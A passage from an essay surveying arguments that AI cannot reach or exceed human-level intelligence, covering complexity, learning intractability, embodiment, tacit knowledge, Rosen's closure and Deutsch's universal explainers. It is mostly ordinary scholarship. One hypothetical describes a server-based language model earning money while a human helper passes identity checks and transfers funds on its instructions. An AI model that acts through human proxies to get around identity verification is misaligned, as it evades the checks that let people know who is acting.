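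Much of the book reviews existing methods, which does not settle Rapaport's question of whether there are others to find. Landgrebe and Smith answer that success would take a discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists as great as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport replies that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. This objection seems decisive against calling the models impossible, but it leaves open the weaker claim that they are so hard to get that people may never get them.

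The book also cites an exact formula for the motion of several bodies under gravity as an example of mathematical impossibility. Simon points out that approximate calculations work very well for this problem. NASA flew a spacecraft at 14,000 miles an hour into an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course. He grants that brains and societies are much harder to model than asteroids, because their parts keep changing. For the sake of argument, he also grants that nobody can adequately model some of these systems.

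### How close a copy has to be

Step 2 of the book's argument requires a machine to emulate the human brain. Rapaport replies that AI researchers aim instead to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, by whatever method. Human ability also covers a range, and a machine only has to get within that range. For example, a self-driving car does not have to be perfectly safe to match human drivers, because they are not either.

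Rapaport is not quite fair in reading the book as demanding a perfect model. Simon reports that Landgrebe and Smith count a model as adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand. But this definition gives them more to prove, because they have to show that no obtainable model is good enough for the purposes that make up intelligence, and some of those purposes tolerate large errors. For example, a person planning a picnic does not need to know the temperature to a tenth of a degree.

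Language was the book's main test case. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith call it impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Language models now respond appropriately in conversations on most subjects, although their training data cover only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. They also make mistakes, and Landgrebe and Smith could say that a long conversation taken as a whole is a harder test. Still, the impossibility of collecting every kind of conversation was a much smaller obstacle than Landgrebe and Smith suggested.

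Simon examines what he calls the emulation argument, which holds that nobody can adequately model brains, so nobody can emulate them closely enough on a computer, and therefore brains are not computers. He replies that "emulate" can mean copying a particular brain or producing another system of the same general kind. A simulation can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes typically do, even though nobody can predict exactly which houses a hurricane will hit a week from now.

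A small calculation shows the same difference. Start with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and keep going. Two sequences that start a millionth apart will usually bear no relation to each other after about twenty steps, since the gap roughly doubles each time on average. If somebody else is running the rule and you know their starting number only roughly, you cannot predict their fiftieth number. But you can easily produce a sequence of the same kind, which spends about half its time above 0.5, as theirs does. In the same way, a machine that could not predict what you will decide tomorrow might still make decisions as well as you do. (This example does not show that anyone can find the rule that a brain follows, which is the harder part.)

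Simon adds that the same difficulty affects artificial networks. If you do not know a network's exact weights, you cannot build a copy that always makes the same choices, because one slightly stronger connection can change a close decision and everything that follows. So our inability to copy a particular brain exactly is no reason to think that brains do not compute.

The book also briefly argues that no program can adequately model a complex system, because a running program is always a process in a logic system, the computer. Simon replies that this confuses a working replica with a mathematical description. For example, a computer can forecast an epidemic without reproducing the disease itself.

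### Whether people cope any better

Landgrebe and Smith say that a human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) puts their conclusion simply: AI systems are only models built from data, so they cannot support the sort of coping that people are capable of. His 2024 paper turns this into a "coping argument":

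1. Nobody can adequately model some complex systems on a computer.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by adequately modelling some of those systems.
4. Our brains are therefore not computers.

The wording is Simon's, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that their book contains this argument. The argument is still useful because it shows what someone would have to prove to infer a difference between people and machines from the limits of models.

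Simon thinks that "cope" has two meanings here. It might mean doing as well as we would if we had accurate models of the complex systems around us, which people do not manage. We cannot tell whether it will rain on our street at three o'clock a month from today, so we pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters sometimes elect con men. "Cope" might also mean getting by as well as people already do, with rules of thumb that sometimes fail. There is no reason to think that a computer would need accurate models to do the same, since a rule like packing for both kinds of weather is easy to program.

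This reply does not explain how people deal with situations that no rule of thumb seems to cover, and Landgrebe and Smith could say that intelligence is exactly this ability. But people probably do not do so "without any preparation". Natural selection shaped our brains in past environments, and each of us has learned from years of experience. All of this information comes from the past, as a machine's training data do. If intelligence required a guarantee about the future, humans could not be intelligent either.

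Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system, so some physical process deals with new situations well enough. They would have to show that no program people could obtain can do the same. Simon points out that complexity alone cannot be the answer, because a hurricane is complex and chaotic but does not last long. He finds it hard to name any intellectual ability that computation could not support at least as well as any alternative people can describe. This is more a challenge than a proof, but Landgrebe and Smith have not yet named a specific ability and explained why no program could have it.

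### A theorem about learning from examples

Rapaport criticised the book for lacking a mathematical proof. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered one of their own in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that it is useful to think of human cognition as computation, but object to trying to build human-like systems by training on data. According to a 2024 report on a talk by van Rooij, published in the Dutch online language and literature journal Neerlandistiek, the group calls that attempt "Makeism" and would rather use computational models as theories of how people think.

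The theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. An engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a source *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set length *K*, such that:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε

*B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *Bₛ* is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, and the vertical bars give the number of behaviours in a set. The fraction is the chance of success by blind guessing. For example, if there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and a person might give ten of them, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε may shrink as the situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of their size. The engineer's method also does not have to work every time. These requirements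 are very modest, and if even they were unachievable, real human-level ability would be too.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time doubled with each unit of size, for example, a problem of size 100 would take about 10³⁰ steps. Neerlandistiek describes the problem as NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

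The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which researchers already knew to be intractable. In this problem we draw pairs (*x*, *y*) from some source, where *x* is a string of zeros and ones and *y* is a single 0 or 1. Someone promises us that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to find out which. The reasoning then runs roughly like this:

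1. Suppose that someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if *x* were a situation and *y* a person's behaviour.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will often find a program that beats chance. If not, it cannot find one.
4. By testing what the method finds on new pairs, we could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Nobody can do that, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

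### Hard in the worst case, easy in many others

The second step assumes that the method works on any source of pairs. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof fails here. An engineer who wants a human-like machine needs only a method that works on human behaviour. That method might be useless on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the fourth step does not follow. If AI-by-Learning requires success on every source, the proof holds, but it shows only that no method can quickly learn every function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

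A problem can be hard in general but easy in the cases that occur. Suppose a boat has to visit twenty harbours and return to the first by the shortest route. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. The general problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large map. But if the harbours lie around the shore of a circular lake, the shortest route is to visit them in order along the shore, which takes no search even with 20,000 harbours. A sailor therefore can't use the theorem about the general problem to work out how long planning will take on this lake.

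The same thing happens with learning. Suppose a lamp is connected to twenty switches, which can be set in 1,048,576 ways. If the lamp can follow any rule at all, seeing the results for half of the settings doesn't help you predict the other half. But if you know that only one switch controls the lamp, though not which one or which way up it works, there are just 40 possible rules, and each random setting you try rules out about half of the wrong ones. After twelve tries, you will know the right rule about 99% of the time. Researchers call such an assumption, built into a learning method, an inductive bias. Neerlandistiek's account of the theorem includes the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is one of those assumptions.

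Human behaviour is not arbitrary. Guerzhoy mentions that people's chess moves have to follow the rules of chess, and that natural images have a layered structure that some networks are well suited to learn. He also shows that the proof would apply to tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that nobody can train a computer to recognise the pictures, but researchers did so in 2012.

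Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow almost any set of written instructions, and perhaps no method could learn the results of all of them. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, and points out that their notes on paper might make the learning easier. Hiding information can also make a task unlearnable. If a person encodes messages with a secret list of random numbers, no machine can predict the coded text without the list. But neither could another person, so this doesn't show a gap between people and machines. A repair would also need an exact mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has.

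Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn to behave as people do. Human behaviour may have no structure that a fast enough learning method could exploit, or nobody may ever find the right inductive bias. But children learn their language and customs from a limited number of examples in a few years. If human cognition is computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues are willing to suppose, a fast enough method exists for a learner that starts with a child's brain. They could answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that starting point, and that engineers do not have that long. But engineers can plan ahead, as Chalmers stresses in his evolutionary argument, and they can train a system on what people have already written.

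## The argument from the body and from life

People learned much of what they have written down by handling things, going hungry and getting hurt. A program trained on their writing gets the words without any of that. According to the embodiment thesis, it therefore lacks something that intelligence requires. Holders of the thesis make claims of very different strength:

- Intelligence needs contact with a world, so that something outside the system can show it to be wrong.
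- Intelligence needs a body that senses and acts.
- Intelligence needs a living body, one that maintains itself and can die.

A weather program that compares its forecasts with thermometer readings has contact with a world but no body to act with. A robot vacuum cleaner has both but is not alive. A bacterium meets all three conditions but cannot do algebra, so the claims are that intelligence requires these conditions, not that they are sufficient for it.

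### Contact with a world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that connects symbols only to other symbols with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. The lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, gives the example of a model that learns from text that "fire" goes with "heat" and "smoke" but has never dealt with a fire. This lack of contact raises the question of whether the model's words mean anything, and so whether it understands them. It might also limit what the model can learn and do.

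Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that intelligence needs contact with something outside the system's symbols. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, makes predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. They think prediction does not need this contact, since language models predict text very well without it, but the other three abilities do. A motivated system must rank some outcomes above others, and a program that only predicts does not. To find out what causes what, a system has to act and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs an outside measure of which results were good.

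None of this has to happen in physical space. If a program edits a file and runs it, any error will appear whether or not the program expected it. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model, running on a server, that has to earn a set sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small software tools, compares what each brings in, and expands the ones that earn the most. A human helper passes identity checks and transfers money on its instructions but contributes no ideas.

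The example shows what contact without a body could consist of, but not that anyone can build such a system, because Ma and Narayanan assume that the agent works as well as possible. Their argument also depends heavily on their definition of intelligence. They treat feelings, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, and someone who thinks that setting one's own goals is essential to intelligence will reject the definition.

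A simulated world can provide contact too, but it can correct only mistakes about things its makers put into it. Bakshi cites a 2018 experiment by Peng and colleagues, who trained robot controllers in a simulator with randomly varied physics so that the controllers would not depend on one exact setting. The controllers still transferred imperfectly to real robots. The difference between the simulator and the real world is a distribution shift, and better simulators can reduce it.

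### Skill that nobody can write down

Dreyfus was wrong about chess, but his deeper argument, developed in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), was that people act against a background of know-how that is not a collection of facts. Suppose a robot waiter follows the rule "bring the bill when the customers have stopped eating". They may have stopped because they want dessert, are quarrelling or have found that the fish is raw. We can add exceptions, but those have exceptions too, and any rule about which ones matter will also need interpreting. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because having a body with needs and habits makes some things stand out as relevant. He and his brother Stuart described how learner drivers start with a rule about when to change gear, based on speed, and with experience come to go by the sound and feel of the car.

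The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist who halves her speed must turn four times as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

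The computer scientist Peter Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, a book that came out in 2026 ahead of its copyright date, rests his case against human-level AI on tacit knowledge. His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. It quotes Denning on Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write common sense down as a database of facts. After 40 years Cyc had 25 million entries, and Denning says that they still did not add up to the background an expert relies on. He calls the underlying obstacle "the representation problem":

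1. A computer can process only what has a physical encoding that it can recognise.
2. Tacit knowledge resists encoding, because nobody can put it into words or symbols.
3. Computers therefore cannot acquire human tacit knowledge, and human-level intelligence is impossible without it.

The second step is the weak point. In Denning's example, a virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil how she produces beautiful music. But sensors could record the angle, speed and pressure of her bow hundreds of times a second, and a network trained on the recording could encode something she never described. Polanyi's best-known example of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, which phones now do although nobody wrote out how. Cyc's failure is good evidence against writing common sense down, but little evidence against learning it from examples. An article in Communications of the ACM even criticises AI researchers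 for relying too much on examples, citing a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of them although simple rules were available.

Denning expects neural networks to develop their own tacit knowledge, which people will be unable to read. So his claim must be that machines cannot acquire human tacit knowledge, and he admits that how people hold it "is largely a mystery". If it is, nobody can yet rule out that a machine could learn it. He adds that a robot without a biological body cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing. That may be true, but it concerns felt experience, and the robot might still play well.

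### What robots have learned from examples

Robot learning tests whether a machine can pick up a skill that nobody has written down. In the simplest method, a person guides a robot's arms through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a network until it responds to each image with roughly the movement the person made. Small errors can build up, however. A robot with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error at each step has only a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps. Engineers therefore add examples of recovering from mistakes to the training data, or let the robot practise.

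Bakshi discusses two models from 2024, OpenVLA and π0, which combine a network trained on internet text and pictures with recordings of real robots at work. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that in its own tests π0.5, a successor to π0, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. Later that year the company also let robots learn from their own attempts, and reported that in its tests this roughly doubled how often they completed the hardest tasks in a given time.

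Surgery is a stronger case, because surgeons train for years to acquire skills they cannot fully explain. Also in 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University trained a surgical robot on videos and recorded movements from operations on pig tissue. Nobody had to write down how hard to pull on the tissue, though the training did include some corrections phrased like spoken instructions, such as to move one arm to the left. The robot then clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, without human help. It was slower than a surgeon, and the organs were not in living animals.

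These results refute the claim that machines cannot learn a skill unless someone can describe it, but they do not show that robots are as skilful as people. Ma and Narayanan cite Moravec's paradox, that chess and mathematics are easier for computers than grasping an object. They think that a machine could learn physical intuition from enough images and sound, but concede that a body "may be the only tractable way" to acquire it. If so, a machine without a body could acquire this intuition in principle, but might be unable to in practice.

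Bakshi objects that models like π0 learn in the wrong order. A child handles cups before learning the word "cup", whereas the models get most of their concepts from words and pictures and learn movement afterwards. This difference is real, but it would matter here only if learning in that order permanently prevented the models from acquiring some ability, and Bakshi does not name a task they could never learn as a result.

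### How much thinking depends on the body

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI research had started with the wrong problems. In the 1980s he built robots with no central plan or stored map. One layer of control kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. He argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of remembering. The body can also save computation. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's point that an ant seems to need a sophisticated controller for walking only if we ignore its legs and the ground.

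This approach worked well for insect-like behaviour, but in a 1991 reply, the philosopher David Kirsh doubted that it would extend to tasks that require concepts. Designers have to think about things that don't exist yet, such as an unbuilt bridge, and the world can't serve as its own model of those. In any case, Brooks's robots contained ordinary electronics, so if he was right, the way to build an intelligent machine is to give the electronics a body that can move and sense.

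The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience. In their view, we speak of grasping an idea, of a deadline approaching and of prices going up because our concepts of understanding, time and quantity come from holding, moving and piling things up. If they are right, even abstract thought might need a body, and someone who had never moved would have different concepts, or none.

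However, the origin of a concept does not settle who can later use it. People who lack a particular kind of bodily experience offer a test:

- A 2021 study of people blind from birth found that they agreed with each other less than sighted people do about the colours of particular things. But they made much the same judgements about whether two things of one kind, such as two lemons or two cars, would share a colour, and gave similar reasons.
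- Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that five people born without arms or hands recognised and interpreted other people's hand movements as accurately and quickly as anyone else.
- Children with severe spinal muscular atrophy may never crawl or walk. A 2002 study of children and adolescents with the disease found that their intelligence was in the normal range.

Some evidence also suggests that bodily signals contribute to good judgement. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with frontal lobe damage who could still reason logically but made disastrous decisions. He proposed that they had lost the gut feelings that normally mark an option as bad. But the brain damage itself, rather than the missing signals, might explain their poor decisions. In a 2001 study, people whose spinal injuries had cut off much of the feeling from their bodies did as well as others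 on a gambling task on which Damasio's patients do badly. However, some signals still reach the brain after such an injury, through the blood and nerves that bypass the spine.

Together these studies suggest that no single sense or kind of movement is essential to human intelligence. They can't show that a mind needs no body at all, because everyone in them had a living body, some way of exploring the world, and a brain that evolved in ancestors who moved and saw. In Bakshi's judgment, the claim that a disembodied system cannot achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". He prefers the more moderate view that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. His paper proposes a list of 23 requirements for general intelligence rather than systematically reviewing experiments. He also notes that the evidence is hard to interpret because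 human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. Ma and Narayanan add that every intelligent being so far has been an organism, but that this doesn't show that intelligence requires one.

### A body with something at stake

Some critics see a robot as no improvement on a disembodied program. A living cell constantly remakes its own molecules, a process that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, or self-making, whereas a clock or a computer gets its parts and organisation from outside. The enactive approach, which treats the mind as an activity of living beings, connects self-making with having goals. A cell falls apart without food, so some surroundings are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. *Large Models of What?* (2024) applies this approach to language and contrasts the precarious, embodied way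 people take part in conversation with what language models do.

In a recent statement of this view, Bishop and Nasuto argue that hunger not only causes an animal to look for food but also matters to the animal, because its body depends on being fed. They call a machine with cameras and motors a "tin-can robot" if engineers made and organised all its parts, and they hold that its goals belong to the engineers. More sensors would not help, because a sensor turns light or pressure into numbers, and the program processes only those numbers.

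Proponents of this argument draw on the cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard, who holds that a representation is right if acting on it helps the system to keep itself going. A bacterium that swims towards an artificial sweetener as if it were sugar makes a mistake by its own standard, because it gains no energy. A thermostat does not keep itself going, so when it misreads the temperature it is wrong only by the standard of the people who use it.

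The point about sensors proves little, since the eye also turns light into electrical pulses, and the brain has only those pulses to work with. Bishop and Nasuto would reply that the brain belongs to a body with something to lose. Ma and Narayanan don't think intelligence requires having something to lose. They see survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and think an equally demanding goal in a rich enough digital environment could call for as much intelligence.

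Assigned goals can guide learning, though they may not be the system's own. They do so in chess programs, which beat every human player without caring about anything. Ownership might matter more when nobody has set a task and a system must decide what is worth doing. But a broad assignment such as "keep this hospital supplied" would still leave a machine thousands of smaller goals to set for itself. People did not choose their basic drives either, since natural selection gave them hunger and fear.

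Making promises might be an exception. A second article in Communications of the ACM argues that language models cannot make commitments, partly because they have no body with which to carry them out and would suffer nothing if a relationship broke down. That might be a good reason not to accept a machine's promise, but it doesn't show that the machine couldn't design a bridge.

### From consciousness to general intelligence

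Bishop and Nasuto, whose paper is mostly about consciousness, argue that it depends on self-maintaining physical processes, not on computation. If consciousness also affects what people do, a system that only computes cannot do everything a conscious person does. Near the end of the paper, they conclude that computation alone cannot achieve general intelligence, which they define as the full replication of human intelligence.

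Part of the argument is that computation exists only relative to an observer's interpretation. Suppose a component in a circuit outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the component computes "and", because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts stands for "true", the same component computes "or". Nothing in the component determines which of the two it computes. But if the component controls a robot's brakes, the robot will stop at the same moments whichever way we describe the component. The example therefore does not show a limit on what the machine can do, whatever it shows about consciousness.

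The step from consciousness to ability also depends on whether consciousness affects the brain. Bishop and Nasuto mention three theories on which it does, including Penrose and Hameroff's, but claim only that such an effect is at least possible, which would make their conclusion possible but not established. The effect would also have to be one that no computer could simulate. If consciousness simply made some neurons fire sooner, in a regular way, a program could simulate that.

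They offer a single-celled organism, *Stentor coeruleus*, as evidence that metabolism is fundamental. *Stentor* contracts when something knocks it, but after repeated knocks it contracts less often, and this change can pass to its daughter cells when it divides. It has no neurons and learns by chemically altering the receptors on its surface. This shows that life can learn without a brain, but not that only living things can learn, since spam filters learn too.

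### Rosen's closed loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that a computer cannot fully simulate an organism. He described a living thing as a set of processes that produce one another:

*f*: *A* → *B*

Φ: *B* → *f*

β: *f* → Φ

Metabolism, *f*, turns raw materials *A* into products *B*. Because *f* wears out, a repair process, Φ, uses some of the products to renew it. Φ also wears out, so a third process, β, renews it. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the products *B* can do the work of β, which avoids an endless series of repair processes. The system then produces each of its own processes, a property Rosen called closure to efficient causation. He held that no machine has this property, and that an organism therefore has properties that no program can reproduce. Bishop and Nasuto add a result by Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie that closure is all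 or nothing, so adding parts to a machine never brings it closer to being alive.

A circle of makers is easy to simulate, however. Suppose that enzyme P makes Q, Q makes R, and R makes P. Each hour, every enzyme loses a tenth of its molecules and gains a tenth as many as its maker has. If there are 100 of each, nothing changes. Now remove all of P:

| Hour | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
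| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 19 | 82 | 99 |

The loop rebuilds its missing member, and the three numbers settle at about 67. If we remove all three enzymes, none returns. A defender of Rosen could say that the one-tenth rule comes from outside the loop, whereas an organism produces its own rules. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied to this kind of objection by expressing closure in a formal language that a computer can run. Programs in this language take other programs as inputs and produce them as outputs. Other theorists deny that their account captures what Rosen meant.

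A defender could also say that the simulated loop does not really make itself, because a computer runs it. That is correct, but like the point about the simulated storm, it does not settle whether a simulation could learn or design. Bishop and Nasuto accept that mechanisms can describe every part and process of an organism, and they compare the whole organism to a curved surface, which stays curved even though flat maps can cover it piece by piece. They also point out that short straight lines can approximate a curve as closely as we like. But a navigator can sail around the world with flat charts, so the comparison counts against them on the question of ability.

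### Uses that no list contains

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base a different argument on affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer to a creature with goals. Kauffman often asks how many uses a screwdriver has. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The three argue that nobody could list all its uses in advance or derive the next one from those already known. They say a program works within possibilities that its designers defined, so it cannot find new uses for things as organisms do.

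Suppose you are hanging wallpaper and need a vertical line, but have no plumb line. You tie string to a screwdriver and let it hang. No toolmaker's catalogue lists this use. A program could still find it without an entry linking screwdrivers to wallpaper. It would need to know that a string with a weight on it hangs straight down, that a screwdriver is heavy for its size, and that string will not slip over the wide handle. With 20 objects in the room and ten ways to combine one with another, such as tying and wedging, there are 3,800 combinations to try. A simulator that tests 100 a second would finish in 38 seconds.

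Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could object that somebody chose the ten actions, and that the next problem might require a property missing from the program's description, such as a steel screwdriver's ability to become magnetic. This objection is fair for a program with a fixed vocabulary, but has less force against a system that learns its own descriptions from images and experiments. Still, nobody has shown that any learning method would keep finding useful properties indefinitely, or that people would.

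In one sense, a list could contain every use of a screwdriver. The roughly 10²⁸⁶ strings of 200 letters and spaces include a description of every use that anyone will ever describe so briefly. The list is useless because it does not mark which descriptions are true. An inventor therefore needs a way to pick out promising ideas and test them, and both organisms and machines can test ideas against a world.

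Some evidence suggests that trained systems can find uses for objects that their designers did not foresee. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. When the hiders began locking the ramps away, the seekers found that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not known was possible. The researchers had chosen the basic actions, such as moving and grabbing, and the players needed hundreds of millions of games. A child would learn much faster, but this difference in efficiency does not support Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's claim that machines cannot find such uses at all.

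### Why a living machine need not be made of carbon

If intelligence needs a body that senses and acts, a robot has one. If intelligence needs a living body, engineers would have to make a machine that produces and repairs its own parts and stops working if it doesn't. The definition of autopoiesis does not require carbon, and von Neumann's constructor does not depend on any particular material. Carbon may well be the easiest material to use, since it forms an enormous variety of molecules at moderate temperatures, but that affects whether engineers could build a living machine in practice, not whether one is possible in principle.

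Bishop and Nasuto agree that the material is not what matters. They think it would be dogmatic to rule out artificial consciousness, and they accept that a non-biological system might have the right kind of organisation. They also deny that living tissue is enough. Nasuto and colleagues connected a network of living rat neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes, to a small wheeled robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands that steered it, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of agency or understanding. They attribute this to the lack of a whole animal's metabolism. A simpler explanation is that the culture was far smaller and less organised than a rat's brain. On either explanation, the carbon-based neurons did not make the robot more intelligent.

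## The view that machines could equal people but not exceed them in kind

Deutsch believes that a silicon machine with the right organisation could think as well as people do, but could not surpass them in kind. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A thinking machine would be a universal explainer too. It might think faster and remember more, but it could not understand an idea that people were in principle unable to understand.

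### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create them by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that every thinker must fundamentally work this way. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that a chess program only looks for moves that lead to a fixed goal, whereas a thinking machine could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or could invent a new game.

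Some people worry that such machines might think so well that we would be like insects to them. Deutsch's answer runs roughly as follows:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out the computations of any other computer, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory.
4. A human brain can therefore think anything that a machine can, within those limits.
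5. Technology can remove the difference in speed and memory, because people can use whatever makes machines faster.

The first premise is slightly stronger than the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which implies only that a computer could simulate thinking. The second is a standard result about computers. The third is only approximately true because a brain, like a phone, has limited memory, though a person with enough paper can follow any program.

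### From running a program to understanding

The fourth step moves from carrying out a computation to thinking a thought. Suppose a machine produces a new theory of physics, and you work through its program step by step with pencil and paper, for as long as it takes. You will have carried out every computation the machine did and written down its theory, but you might understand the theory no better than a pupil understands fractions after reciting the rule for dividing them.

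Deutsch's view of apes raises the same difficulty. In *David Deutsch*, Patel's interview with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, because its brain has enough capacity. If so, apes have the hardware for explaining things but don't explain anything, so people must have something extra in their software. Their universal hardware does not rule out software that is better still. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that there is no higher level than the ability to explain.

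The cosmologist Martin Rees suspects that some minds could exceed people's in kind. He reasons that people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, so extraterrestrials might understand something that people can't. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain could only be another computer, exchanging signals with the rest. An artificial device could do the same job, and a person fitted with one would gain the missing ability. This is a good reason to think people could acquire new abilities. But an ape fitted with a human intellect could understand quantum mechanics too, and nobody concludes from this that ordinary apes are in the same class as people.

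In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that believing other minds could understand things we never could is like believing in the supernatural. But dogs can't understand eclipses, and eclipses aren't supernatural. Deutsch would say that dogs don't create explanations at all, whereas people have crossed the only threshold there is. The history of science gives this some support, because people went from making campfires to developing quantum mechanics without any obvious change in their brains. However, that history consists of things people managed to explain, so it is a poor guide to whether there are things they can't explain.

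Patel asks whether all humans are universal explainers, since more than a fifth of American adults in one survey could not do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributes this to their ideas and interests, not their hardware. Patel objects that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggests that some unknown factor in how adults treat the twins might be responsible. This reply is weak because he doesn't identify the factor. But his position could still be right if people had large inborn differences, as long as they differed only in speed and memory.

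### Whether people are general at all

Several AI researchers doubt that human intelligence is general. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two search methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose one forecaster always predicts that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, and another always predicts the opposite. If each day is either sunny or rainy, there are eight possible sequences of three days, with two forecasts to make in each. Each forecaster gets eight of the 16 forecasts right, as would a forecaster using any other method. The first does better in real life only because the weather often stays the same from one day to the next.

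The theorem therefore applies to all minds, and gives no reason to expect machines to exceed people. The AI researcher François Chollet pointed out in 2019 that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, while the laws of physics make some problems much more relevant than others. So it also leaves open whether human intelligence is general across the problems that exist in our universe.

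Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its experience and what it knew at the start. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent at learning chess. By this definition, human intelligence is general only relative to the tasks people meet. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes one of Chollet's examples of a task outside that range, which is finding the longest route through a set of points. People do worse at this than a very simple rule, although they are fairly good at finding a short route. Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the highest possible. On his account, a machine could exceed people by learning the same things from less experience,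 which is a difference in degree, or by learning things they can't.

Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. AI systems can predict a person's age and whether they smoke from a photograph of the retina, and he thinks no unaided human could learn to do this. People are therefore not general, and a general AI would already be a superintelligence, far beyond any human. This conclusion follows mainly from his definition. He adds that a machine could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing between them, but that machine would itself be one larger algorithm, and the theorem would still apply to it.

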